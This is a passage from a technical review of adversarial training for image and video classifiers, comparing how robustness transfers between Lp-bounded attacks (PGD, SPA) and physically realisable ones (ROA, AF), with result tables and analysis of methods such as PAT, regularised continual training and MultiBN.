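A toy model, which appears in none of these papers, gives a rough idea of what to expect. It scores a frame by the average brightness of its 112 × 112 = 12,544 pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1. The frame starts entirely black. The model labels it "dark" unless the score passes a threshold, and the attacker tries to push the score above that threshold.

| Attack | Calculation | Largest shift | Beyond what PGD reaches | Beyond what ROA reaches |
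|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4/255 | 0.0157 | – | 0 |
| SPA | 100/12,544 | 0.0080 | 0 | 0 |
| ROA | 900/12,544 | 0.072 | 0.056 | – |
| AF | 4,080/12,544 | 0.325 | 0.310 | 0.254 |

The last two columns give the distance in the tighter bound when the score is the only feature. A threshold just high enough to stop PGD also stops SPA, but not ROA or AF, which can shift the score 4.6 and 21 times as far as PGD, respectively. A threshold set for ROA stops PGD and SPA but not AF.

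The toy model predicts that PGD training protects only against SPA, while ROA training protects against both Lp-bounded attacks but not against AF, the other physically realisable attack. Two attacks from the same group can therefore be further apart than two from different groups. The size of the shift matters, and AF covers far more of the frame than ROA.

If all the weight were inside one rectangle instead of spread equally, ROA could shift the score 64 times as much as PGD, so PGD training gives even less protection against ROA when the evidence is concentrated in one place. SPA picks its pixels at random, so on average they hold 0.8% of the total weight, however it is distributed.

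The prediction that ROA training protects against PGD holds for a wider range of weights. Sixteen 30 × 30 rectangles are enough to cover the frame. Let $W$ be the largest sum of absolute weights in any one rectangle. On a mid-grey frame, ROA can shift the score by $0.5W$ by using that rectangle, while PGD can shift it by at most $16W\times 4/255$, or about $0.25W$. Any linear model that withstands ROA in every position on such a frame therefore also withstands PGD.

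Real networks don't behave like the linear score. Sixteen rectangles of 70 × 70 pixels also cover the face images that Wu and colleagues used, so the same calculation applies, but their models trained on such rectangles classified at most 3.4% of images correctly under L∞ attacks with a limit of 4/255. These networks must resist rectangles in a way that a linear score can't. They may learn to give little weight to a garish block while staying sensitive to faint changes elsewhere. Lo and Patel also report that, on video, training on one group of attacks typically fails against the other.

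### Training on changes that people would miss

Another approach is to train on a much larger set of changes, so that fewer attacks are new. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, aim to include every change that a person wouldn't notice. They approximate human perception with LPIPS, a learned distance that also appears in MultiRobustBench.

LPIPS passes both images through an image classifier and records the activations, the numbers that each layer computes at each position. It scales the activations at every position to length 1, divides those of each layer by the square root of its number of positions, and joins them into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance between two images is

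$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

To check this against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original image and an attacked version for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across the attacks, the average LPIPS distance, computed with the AlexNet network, correlated at 0.94 with how often people saw a difference.

Their strongest attack looks for an image $\tilde x$ that maximises

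$$\mathcal L\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big).$$

The first term is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The second is a penalty that applies only when the image exceeds the allowed distance $\varepsilon$. The attack adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds an image within the limit that the model misclassifies. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version of the attack, which follows a fixed schedule for $\lambda$ and may exceed the limit.

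The table gives accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. PAT trained on none of the five attacks shown.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

PAT's advantage over L2 training comes entirely from higher accuracy against StAdv and recolouring, and it does slightly worse against the other three attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best PAT model reached a union accuracy of 27.8%, compared with 21.4% for a model that trained on the worst of four attacks each time and took four times as long to train. But the PAT model's clean accuracy was lower, at 71.6% compared with 84.0%. The perceptual attack still cut the accuracy of the PAT model in the table to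 2.4%.

PAT succeeds largely because its training set already covers much of what the other attacks do. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all the images vulnerable to L2 attacks or StAdv were also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. By the stricter standard of Dai and colleagues, these attacks are hardly unforeseen. Adding variation regularisation to PAT on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under the perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8%, but raised union accuracy over the other attacks only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

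Laidlaw and colleagues place patches outside their set because people may see them, and don't test any. But a small sticker might fall within the limit although anyone could see it. LPIPS averages over positions within each layer, so a tiny patch adds little distance however bright its colours. ROA covers 7% of the frame and AF almost a third, so both are more likely to fall outside. Lo and Patel state that the robustness from PAT does not extend to physically realisable attacks. LPIPS also compares still images, so applying it frame by frame would miss flicker.

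### Updating the model after a new attack appears

No training set is likely to cover every future attack. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that defenders should therefore also plan how to recover. They want a model to have low error on attacks already seen and higher but limited error on a new one. The model should return to low error within a set time and stay accurate on clean inputs throughout.

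A defender facing a new attack may see only the attacked inputs that arrive after deployment. In an easier situation, called continual adaptive robustness, the defender learns how the attack works and can generate examples of it. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence for the easier situation.

Their method rests on a new bound that doesn't require one attack set to contain the other. Let $r_1(x)$ be the furthest that the first attack can move the logits of input $x$ from their clean values, and $r_2(x)$ the same for the second attack. If the first attack causes the larger loss, then

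$$L_1(h)-L_2(h)\le \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(r_1(x_i)+r_2(x_i)\big)+D.$$

Here $h$ gives the logits, $M$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the logits, and $D$ accounts for the finite sample of $n$ inputs. The bound applies to PGD and ROA without taking a union.

The term $r_2$ is unnecessary, though. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so $L_2$ is at least the clean loss. $L_1$ can exceed the clean loss only by as much as the first attack moves the logits. The limit therefore depends on the more harmful attack. If that attack is an unforeseen patch, making the logits steadier under PGD doesn't lower the limit unless they also become steadier under the patch. The 2022 theory needed an expansion function to make the same connection.

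The training method adds a penalty $R$, which is the furthest that the training attack can move the logits from their clean values, averaged over the training inputs. Variation is at least $R$ and at most $2R$. The table shows the results of different penalties for CIFAR-10 models trained against only one attack. The union covers twelve attacks, including the eight core ones from ImageNet-UA.

| Training attack | Penalty | Training attack | StAdv | Recolouring | Kaleidoscope | Union of 12 |
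|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | none | 70.0% | 0.8% | 33.7% | 30.1% | 0.1% |
| L2 | variation | 70.4% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 32.3% | 5.4% |
| L2 | clean to attacked | 70.3% | 17.4% | 51.0% | 28.8% | 5.9% |
| L2 | random noise | 66.7% | 26.2% | 60.2% | 31.4% | 6.2% |
| L∞ | none | 51.0% | 6.3% | 56.3% | 39.4% | 1.3% |
| L∞ | variation | 51.5% | 19.0% | 62.1% | 43.2% | 5.1% |
| L∞ | clean to attacked | 51.5% | 19.5% | 61.0% | 39.9% | 5.5% |
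| L∞ | random noise | 40.6% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 38.4% | 8.4% |

The method in the random-noise row penalises changes in the logits under unoptimised noise, which takes less compute. It gave the highest union accuracy but made the model less robust to the attack it was trained on. Of the three new attacks shown, accuracy improved least under kaleidoscope, the polygon attack. There, the new penalty changed accuracy by about one point or less in either direction, compared with gains of 13 to 17 points against StAdv. Kaleidoscope is the attack in these experiments most similar to a patch, so the results give little reason to expect the penalty to help against patches.

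### Four attacks in sequence

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on L2 attacks and then introduced StAdv, L∞ attacks and recolouring one at a time. After each new attack they fine-tuned the model for ten passes through the data.

| Stage and method | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial L2 training | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
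| Initial L2 training, with penalty | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| After all updates, newest attack only | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, with penalty | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |
| After all updates, sampling known attacks | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| The same, with penalty | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |
| After all updates, worst known attack | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% |

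A model trained only on the newest attack loses robustness to earlier ones. Without the penalty, continuing to sample old attacks raised the final union accuracy from 2.5% to 29.4%. Adding the penalty raised it by another 5.5 percentage points. Training on the worst known attack for each image, without any penalty, gave slightly higher accuracy still, but its updates took almost twice as long in total.

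The regularised model had a union accuracy of 31.3% over all four attacks when it had been trained on only one of them, and three rounds of updates added less than four points. Adapting to one new attack can also make a model more vulnerable to another it has not yet been trained on. After the first update, which added StAdv to the L2 attacks used in training, accuracy under the still unseen L∞ attacks fell from 34.0% to 15.4%, and union accuracy fell to 15.3%.

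The method's main advantage is speed. Each regularised update took about three hours, whereas training from scratch on the worst of all four attacks took 61 hours and reached a union accuracy of 37.4%. On the two other image datasets in the study, training from scratch worked better than fine-tuning. Each update also requires generating the new attack during training, so a defender facing an attack that uses a lamp or a printed texture would first have to simulate it digitally.

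## Video models trained on one attack and tested on four

Most of the evidence so far comes from still images. For video, Lo and Patel ran the most direct test of whether a defence carries over to other attacks. They trained a separate model on each of their four attacks, then ran all four attacks against every model. Each model was a 3D ResNeXt-101, a large 3D convolutional network, fine-tuned on UCF-101 from pretrained weights. Each attack used full knowledge of the model and took five steps. PGD changes the whole frame, SPA scattered pixels, ROA a rectangle and AF the border.

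The table gives the percentage of clips each model classified correctly. Bold marks the attack used in training.

| Trained on | Clean | PGD | SPA | ROA | AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean clips only | 89.0 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| PGD | 78.6 | **49.0** | 67.1 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| SPA | 83.5 | 36.9 | **69.5** | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| ROA | 82.6 | 12.5 | 17.6 | **69.0** | 54.0 |
| AF | 84.6 | 7.1 | 12.2 | 3.9 | **80.5** |

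PGD training protected the model against SPA nearly as well as SPA training did, but it gave almost no protection against ROA. Under AF, the PGD-trained model did slightly worse than the undefended one. SPA training showed the same pattern, though it protected less against PGD than PGD training did.

ROA training worked well against AF, with 54.0% accuracy, although AF repaints more than four times as many pixels as ROA does. It added only about nine points against each of PGD and SPA. AF training gave the highest accuracy in the table on its own attack but very low accuracy on the others, with 3.9% even against ROA, the other physically realisable attack.

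### How much of the protection carries over

The raw figures are hard to compare across columns because some attacks are harder to resist than others. Dai and colleagues' comparison with specialists suggests a remedy. Let $\mathrm{acc}(A,B)$ be the accuracy under attack $B$ of a model trained on attack $A$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for training on clean clips only. The share of the specialist's gain that carries over is

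$$C(A\to B)=\frac{\mathrm{acc}(A,B)-\mathrm{acc}(\varnothing,B)}{\mathrm{acc}(B,B)-\mathrm{acc}(\varnothing,B)}.$$

For PGD training and the SPA attack, this is (67.1 − 8.4) / (69.5 − 8.4), or 96%. The other values, also calculated from Lo and Patel's figures, are below.

| Trained on | PGD | SPA | ROA | AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | – | 96% | 7% | −1% |
| SPA | 74% | – | 3% | −1% |
| ROA | 20% | 15% | – | 66% |
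| AF | 8% | 6% | 5% | – |

Three of the twelve values are 66% or more, and the rest are 20% or less. Lo and Patel conclude that training on one attack helps somewhat against the other attack in its group but typically fails against attacks in the other group. They specifically mention that training on PGD or ROA works well against the other attack in its group, but they don't discuss why AF training fails against ROA.

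### Why training on borders might not help against rectangles

One possible reason is that AF always attacks the outer ten pixels of the frame, which rarely contain much of the action, so a model can learn to ignore them. This would explain why the AF-trained model lost only 4.1 points under its own attack, from 84.6% to 80.5%. Ignoring the border would not help against ROA, because on average 91% of a randomly placed 30 × 30 rectangle falls within the area the border surrounds.

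ROA training rules out this shortcut by moving the rectangle in every frame. The model has to handle a block of arbitrary colours wherever it appears, sometimes at the edge. Border pixels are covered only about a fifth as often as interior ones, so the strong result against AF suggests that the model learned something that does not depend on position.

Rao and colleagues expected the same problem with images, where training on patches in a fixed place should generalise poorly to patches elsewhere. But nobody has tested whether the AF-trained video model ignores the border. If it does, blacking out the border of clean clips should barely affect it, and moving the attacked band ten pixels inwards should make it fail.

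### Size or group

If attack size determined whether protection carries over, training on a larger attack would protect against smaller ones but not the reverse. Measured by the sum of all the changes an attack can make to a clip, the limits are 12,000 for SPA, about 23,600 for PGD, 108,000 for ROA and 489,600 for AF. By L2 norm, PGD is smaller than SPA, but ROA and AF are still the two largest.

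Size correctly predicts that PGD and SPA training will fail against ROA and AF. But it wrongly predicts that ROA training will protect against PGD and SPA, as it would in the linear model described earlier. It also predicts that AF training will protect against every other attack, but AF training protects least against attacks it wasn't trained on. If the three large values in the table count as successes and the other nine as failures, size correctly predicts only five of the twelve results by either measure.

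Group membership correctly predicts eleven of the twelve results, missing only the failure of AF training against ROA. Predicting that training never carries over to another attack would get nine right, so the evidence for the groups rests mainly on four results: the two between PGD and SPA, and the two between ROA and AF. The groups also don't explain what their members have in common. Lo and Patel attribute the pattern to similar distributions of changes within each group, but they assumed this from the start, and the AF result fits it poorly.

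The position and spread of an attack's changes may explain more. PGD and SPA both scatter their changes over the whole frame, so a model may resist both by pooling evidence from many places. ROA concentrates its changes in one block, so a model has to discount the whole block. AF also changes a continuous region, but its fixed position allows a simpler solution. This explanation fits all twelve results, but it was devised to fit them, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

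### Training on a larger set is not enough

Training on a larger attack may protect less well against a smaller one, even when the larger attack can make every change the smaller one can. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, trained 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF-101 with PGD at several limits. Against PGD with a limit of 4/255, a model trained at that limit had 40.5% accuracy, compared with 24.8% for a model trained at 12/255. Training at the larger limit had cut clean accuracy to 34.3%, so the model had few correct predictions to preserve under attack. It still kept 72% of its clean accuracy, compared with 58% for the model trained at 4/255.

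*MultAV* (Lo and Patel, 2020) compares attacks that cover the same region but change it by different rules. The new attack multiplies a pixel's colour values within a fixed ratio instead of adding to them. The table gives the accuracy of a smaller network, 3D ResNet-18, on UCF-101 under the multiplicative attacks.

| Region attacked | Trained on clean clips | Trained on additive version | Trained on multiplicative version |
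|---|---|---|---|
| AF border | 0.3% | 51.2% | 66.4% |
| ROA rectangle | 2.3% | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| SPA pixels | 4.0% | 54.7% | 55.5% |

The model trained on additive AF got 77% of the specialist's gain against multiplicative AF, while in the cross-test AF training got 5% of the gain against ROA. This is only weak evidence that position matters, because the additive attack can give a pixel any colour and so can reproduce whatever the multiplicative one does. The additive model's 15-point shortfall against a specialist trained on a smaller set of changes needs explaining.

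### An experiment with matched budgets

To separate the explanations, the attacks should be equal in size but differ in shape or position. A border two pixels wide has 880 pixels in a 112 × 112 frame, almost the same as ROA's 900. Adding an SPA attack with 900 pixels a frame would give three attacks of nearly equal size, all of which let the attacker choose any colours. At AF's full size, the ten-pixel border, which has 4,080 pixels, could be compared with a 64 × 64 rectangle, which has 4,096.

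If protection depends on size, training on any of these matched attacks should protect about equally well against the others. If it depends on the groups, training on the rectangle should protect against the border, and vice versa, but training on either should not protect against scattered pixels. To test position, the experiment also needs a rectangle that never moves and a frame-shaped band that does. If protection depends on position, training on the moving versions should protect against the fixed ones, but training on the fixed versions should protect much less against the moving ones.

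PGD needs a different kind of matching because it changes the whole frame. Researchers could adjust its limit until a PGD specialist's accuracy equals that of a specialist on the masked attacks. They would also need to repeat the comparison at several strengths, since *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) finds, for attacks on images, that a wide range of sizes is necessary to judge whether robustness transfers. Lo and Patel varied the attack budgets only for an undefended model and two models trained on several attacks, so the cross-test uses just one strength for each attack.

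### Mean and union accuracy

Lo and Patel report the mean of five accuracies, including the one on clean clips. The undefended model scores 20.6% on this measure, and clean clips account for 17.8 percentage points of that. The middle two columns below are calculated from their results and exclude clean clips.

| Trained on | Mean, with clean clips | Mean of four attacks | Mean of three unforeseen attacks | Union |
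|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean clips only | 20.6% | 3.5% | – | 0.0% |
| PGD | 40.1% | 30.4% | 24.2% | 0.3% |
| SPA | 38.6% | 27.4% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| ROA | 47.1% | 38.3% | 28.0% | 7.9% |
| AF | 37.7% | 25.9% | 7.7% | 2.1% |

AF training has the lowest mean of the four defences but the second-highest union accuracy. PGD training has a higher mean because it resists both PGD and SPA, but its union accuracy is near zero because AF defeats it on almost every clip. The AF-trained model is weak against three attacks, but none of them defeats it quite as often as AF defeats the PGD-trained model.

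This reversal matters little in practice, since a defence that works on 2.1% of clips is not much better than one that works on 0.3%. The mean over unforeseen attacks is a more useful measure of how well a defence carries over to new attacks, and AF training is clearly the worst by that measure. ROA training does best on every measure, but an attacker who can choose among the four attacks still defeats it on more than 92% of clips.

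### Would stronger attacks change the pattern?

Kinfu and Vidal criticise Lo and Patel's experiments as limited to weak attacks. Their own tests show how much the step size matters. On an undefended 3D ResNeXt-101, PGD was very weak if its steps were too small, and it also lost strength if they were too large. The best step size was roughly

$$\hat\alpha \approx 0.2(\varepsilon+1),$$

with the step $\hat\alpha$ and the limit $\varepsilon$ both in 255ths of the colour range. For Lo and Patel's limit of 4, the best step is therefore about 1. That is the step size Lo and Patel list for their additive PGD attack in the multiplicative study, where the limit is also 4. For ROA, AF and SPA they list steps of 70, large enough to turn black into white in four. If they used the same settings in the cross-test, poorly chosen step sizes are unlikely to be its main weakness.

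Five steps may still be too few. The failures in the cross-test would remain failures under a stronger attack, because a longer search could only lower the 5.0% and 3.9% results. The successes are less certain, because longer searches greatly weakened Rao and colleagues' patch-trained image model and nobody has run a comparable test on the ROA-trained or AF-trained video models. Such a test matters most for the 54.0% result for ROA training against AF.

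### Later tests on video

Later studies disagree about whether PGD training helps against ROA and AF. In *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Lo and Patel (2024) tested OUDefend, which combines PGD training with a network that removes noise from the model's internal features. OUDefend, trained at a limit of 1/255, was 58.6% accurate under PGD at that limit but only 13.6% accurate under ROA covering a tenth of the frame. An undefended model was 7.0% accurate under ROA, so the earlier failure largely recurred.

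Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, found that the defence carried over to other attacks much more. They trained three networks, one of them the transformer Video Swin, with PGD at a limit of 8/255 and tested them on nine other attacks, including SPA, ROA and AF. The table compares PGD-trained models on UCF-101, with the undefended model's accuracy in parentheses.

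| Source and model | Clean | SPA | ROA | AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and Patel, 3D ResNeXt-101 | 78.6% (89.0%) | 67.1% (8.4%) | 5.0% (0.5%) | 0.6% (1.6%) |
| Wang and colleagues, 3D ResNet-18 | 42.5% (51.1%) | 27.4% (0.2%) | 35.4% (15.3%) | 24.4% (1.1%) |
| Wang and colleagues, 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 40.0% (50.4%) | 17.5% (2.0%) | 34.8% (18.7%) | 11.7% (0.0%) |
| Wang and colleagues, Video Swin | 40.2% (59.9%) | 29.6% (0.7%) | 31.1% (7.4%) | 25.5% (5.4%) |

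In Lo and Patel's test, a PGD-trained model does far better against SPA than against ROA, but here all three networks do better against ROA than against SPA. Taken at face value, these results would undermine the claim that PGD training protects only against attacks in its own group.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. Wang and colleagues do not give the budgets of the nine attacks, and their ROA was probably weaker than Lo and Patel's, since it left two undefended networks with 15% to 19% accuracy. They also don't say whether they recomputed each attack for each defended model. Reusing attacks computed on an undefended model would produce a similar pattern, with accuracy near zero for that model and far higher for the defended ones.

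Some of the figures are also hard to believe. On HMDB-51, the PGD-trained 3D ResNet-18 was right on 15.7% of clean clips and 27.2% of clips attacked with ROA. An attack that raises the loss should not correct so many wrong answers, so something other than the attack probably differed between the two tests. The PGD-trained Video Swin has the same problem on UCF-101, scoring 40.2% on clean clips and 43.7% under PGD with a limit of 10/255. The transformer results are therefore too doubtful to show whether the earlier pattern holds beyond convolutional networks.

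The PGD-trained results for the two convolutional networks on UCF-101 don't have this contradiction, but ordinary PGD overstated both networks' robustness. At a limit of 10/255, accuracy fell from 39.8% under PGD to 30.4% under AutoAttack on one network, and from 36.2% to 24.3% on the other. Lo and Patel's 49.0% under PGD may be too high for the same reason.

Wang and colleagues' main proposal changes how the model trains on small perturbations. The method separates each frame into a blurred picture and fine detail, moves the detail to later frames, then recombines them. A stronger version also mixes in detail from other clips. The method then runs a single PGD step and penalises the model for giving different predictions on the weakly and strongly altered clips. Compared with PGD training on 3D ResNet-18, this raised accuracy by about four to five points against each of SPA, ROA and AF,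 and cut training time from 102 to 40 minutes. If these gains are real, how well a defence works against other attacks depends on more than the attack used in training.

Kinfu and Vidal ran one of the few tests on flicker. They trained a model on four attacks: a patch, a border, and two attacks that concentrate on the frames where changes do most harm. The model's accuracy was between 67.5% and 80.2% on those attacks and 53.1% on flicker, which was not used in training. An undefended model scored 42.3% on flicker. The gain of about 11 points is uncertain because the test used only 100 videos, and the flicker was added digitally rather than produced by a lamp.

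No one appears to have trained a video transformer on ROA or AF and published its robustness to the other attacks. In VCR-Bench, the newest and broadest of these comparisons, Plinskiy and colleagues include 30 video classifiers, many of them transformers, but their 14 attacks include neither ROA nor AF, and none of their ten defences is adversarial training.

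## Training a video model on several attacks at once

In the cross-test of four attacks on video, no single training attack gave good protection against both Lp-bounded and physically realisable attacks, so a defender who expects both kinds has to train on both. Simply mixing the attacks lowers accuracy, so Lo and Patel proposed MultiBN, a network that keeps the attacks partly separate.

### Combining the losses

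Suppose the defender knows $N$ attacks, with allowed sets $\mathcal S_1,\dots,\mathcal S_N$. The loss under attack $i$ is

$$\ell_i(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, introduced two ways to combine these losses:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(x,y)\Big]\quad(\text{AVG}),\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_i\ \ell_i(x,y)\Big]\quad(\text{MAX}).$$

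AVG trains on every attacked version of an input. MAX also runs every attack, but trains only on the version with the highest loss. This is ordinary adversarial training on the union of the sets, so MAX is a direct way to train for union accuracy. The largest of $N$ losses is at most $N$ times their average, so a low AVG loss also limits the worst loss, but more loosely.

Multi steepest descent, or MSD, comes from Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. It combines the attacks within a single search. From the current change $\delta^t$, MSD computes one candidate for each attack and keeps the one with the highest loss:

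$$\delta_i^{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal S_i}\big(\delta^t+s_i(\nabla_x L)\big),\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\delta_k^{t+1}\ \text{ with }\ k=\arg\max_i L(\theta,x+\delta_i^{t+1},y).$$

The step $s_i$ depends on the attack. For PGD, it changes every value by the same amount, and for a patch, it changes only the values inside the patch. The model then trains on the one attacked input that the search returns.

### Why the attacks compete

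A small example, similar to one that Tramèr and Boneh analyse, shows that it can be impossible to resist two attacks at once. Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability 95%. Each input also has many weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

An attacker with an L1 limit of 2 can flip the strong feature. An attacker with an L∞ limit of $2\eta$ can shift every weak feature enough to change the sign of its mean. A model can easily resist either attack alone. It can rely on the strong feature against the L∞ attack, or on the weak features against the L1 attack if there are enough of them.

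A positive input under the L∞ attack has the same distribution as a negative input under the L1 attack. In both cases, the strong feature is +1 with a probability of 95% and the weak features have mean $-\eta$. Since the two kinds of input have opposite labels, a model's accuracies on them add up to 100%. The same holds with the labels swapped, so the average accuracy over the two attacks is at most 50%, no better than chance.

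*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) derives a milder conflict between Lp attacks and attacks that recolour an image. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A small L2 attack with limit $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, so a robust model needs a short gradient. But the model must also react to some direction $u$ that distinguishes the classes, which the paper writes as $\langle g,u\rangle\ge C$. The shortest gradient that satisfies this has length $C/\|u\|_2$.

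To resist recolouring as well, the gradient must be perpendicular to the set $V$ of directions in which colours change. Its length is then at least

$$\frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}(u,V)}.$$

If $u$ is at an angle of 30° to $V$, this distance is half the length of $u$, so the gradient has to be twice as long and a small L2 attack does twice the harm. The same formula covers a patch in a fixed place, with $V$ as the pixels under the patch. It is less informative about ROA, because a model can't ignore every position where the attack might place a rectangle. The analysis also covers only very small changes.

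Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured such conflicts on CIFAR-10 in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. They started with an image classifier trained on L∞ attacks, fine-tuned it for three epochs on each attack in turn, and recorded how accuracy under the other attacks changed. Fine-tuning on Lp attacks helped against most image effects, such as snow and fog, but fine-tuning on most of those effects reduced Lp robustness. The changes added up to a small loss in accuracy.

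### Three sets of normalisation statistics

Lo and Patel attribute the cost of mixed training mainly to batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales each channel of a network's features:

$$\hat x=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\xi}}+\beta.$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance over a batch of inputs. At test time, the layer uses running averages from training instead. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and the small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero.

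If a batch mixes clean and attacked clips, batch normalisation uses the same mean and variance for both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a channel has mean 0 on clean clips and 4 on patched ones, with variance 1 on each. A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 2 and variance 5. Before applying $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the layer therefore gives clean clips a mean of −0.89 and patched clips a mean of +0.89, with variance 0.2 each, rather than giving each type the intended mean of 0 and variance of 1.

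Some evidence suggests that attacks shift these statistics. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, found clearly different running means and variances for clean images and for images under L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. But this doesn't prove that normalisation causes the loss of robustness.

MultiBN gives every normalisation layer three branches, each with its own mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$, scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. One branch trains on clean clips, one on PGD clips for Lp-bounded attacks, and one on ROA clips for physically realisable attacks. The branches share all the other weights, so the extra ones add few parameters.

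A separate detector, a small 3D ResNet-18, decides how much each branch counts. Picking the single most likely branch would have no usable derivative, so MultiBN uses a smooth substitute called Gumbel-Softmax:

$$\rho_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{3}\exp\big((\log\pi_j+G_j)/\tau\big)},\qquad \hat z=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\rho_k z_k.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the detector's probability for class $i$. (Lo and Patel call these values logits, but logits can be negative, which would make the logarithm undefined.) $G_i$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and $z_k$ is the output of branch $k$. A lower temperature $\tau$ brings the weights closer to selecting a single branch. Lo and Patel set $\tau$ to 1.

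The detector and the video classifier train together. Let $\delta_1$ be the change found by PGD and $\delta_2$ the change found by ROA. The joint loss is

$$\mathbb E\Big[L(x,y)+\lambda L_{\det}(x,0)+\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big(L(x+\delta_i,y)+\lambda L_{\det}(x+\delta_i,i)\Big)\Big].$$

$L$ penalises predicting the wrong action label, and $L_{\det}$ penalises predicting the wrong input type (0 for clean, 1 for Lp-bounded, 2 for physically realisable). The weight $\lambda$ on $L_{\det}$ is 0.1.

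### An AF clip passes through the network

AF, the attack on the border of each frame, plays no part in training. Here is what happens to an AF clip at test time:

1. The attacker, who knows the whole network, optimises the outer ten pixels of each frame for five steps. The gradients run through the detector as well as the branches.
2. The detector assigns probabilities to the three types it knows. It has no "unknown" class. Lo and Patel expect it to place AF with the physically realisable attacks, since a border of strong colours is more like an ROA rectangle than like faint noise.
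3. Gumbel-Softmax turns the probabilities into weights, perhaps 0.04 for the clean branch, 0.01 for the Lp branch and 0.95 for the physical branch.
4. Every normalisation layer rescales the clip's features in all three ways and adds up the results with those weights. The next layer receives features that come mostly, but not entirely, from the physical branch.
5. The last layer picks an action. On UCF-101, it picks the right one for 44.3% of AF clips.

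### What MultiBN gains

Lo and Patel compared MultiBN with AVG, MAX and MSD on UCF-101, using 3D ResNeXt-101. They trained every defence on clean, PGD and ROA clips. For the last row, they chose the correct branch by hand for every clip.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | ROA | SPA (unforeseen) | AF (unforeseen) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| AVG | 68.9% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 49.6% | 18.5% | 17.3% |
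| MAX | 72.8% | 32.5% | 31.0% | 49.4% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| MSD | 70.2% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 56.0% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| MultiBN | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 53.7% | 44.3% | 34.8% |
| MultiBN, branch chosen by hand | 83.7% | 46.4% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 57.0% | 40.7% |

MultiBN doubles the union accuracy of AVG, and most of its advantage comes from AF. It also loses less robustness to the known attacks. Compared with models trained on PGD or ROA alone, MultiBN loses about 4 points against PGD and 10 against ROA, while AVG loses about 11 and 18.

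MSD has almost no robustness to ROA, although ROA was one of its training attacks. Its results look like those of a model trained only on PGD. MSD's search may end with a perturbation within the PGD limit for nearly every clip, because each PGD candidate reduces the pixel changes in any existing patch to at most 4/255. If so, the training data rarely included a full-strength patch. Lo and Patel don't report which attack MSD's search selected most often.

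The pattern is similar on another network, 3D Wide ResNet-50. MultiBN had 48.1% accuracy against AF and 37.8% union accuracy, while AVG had 3.5% on both. On HMDB-51, the harder dataset, MultiBN still came first, but with only 7.8% accuracy against AF (2.8% for AVG) and 5.0% union accuracy (1.4% for AVG). An attacker who can choose among the four attacks therefore defeats MultiBN on 95% of HMDB-51 clips.

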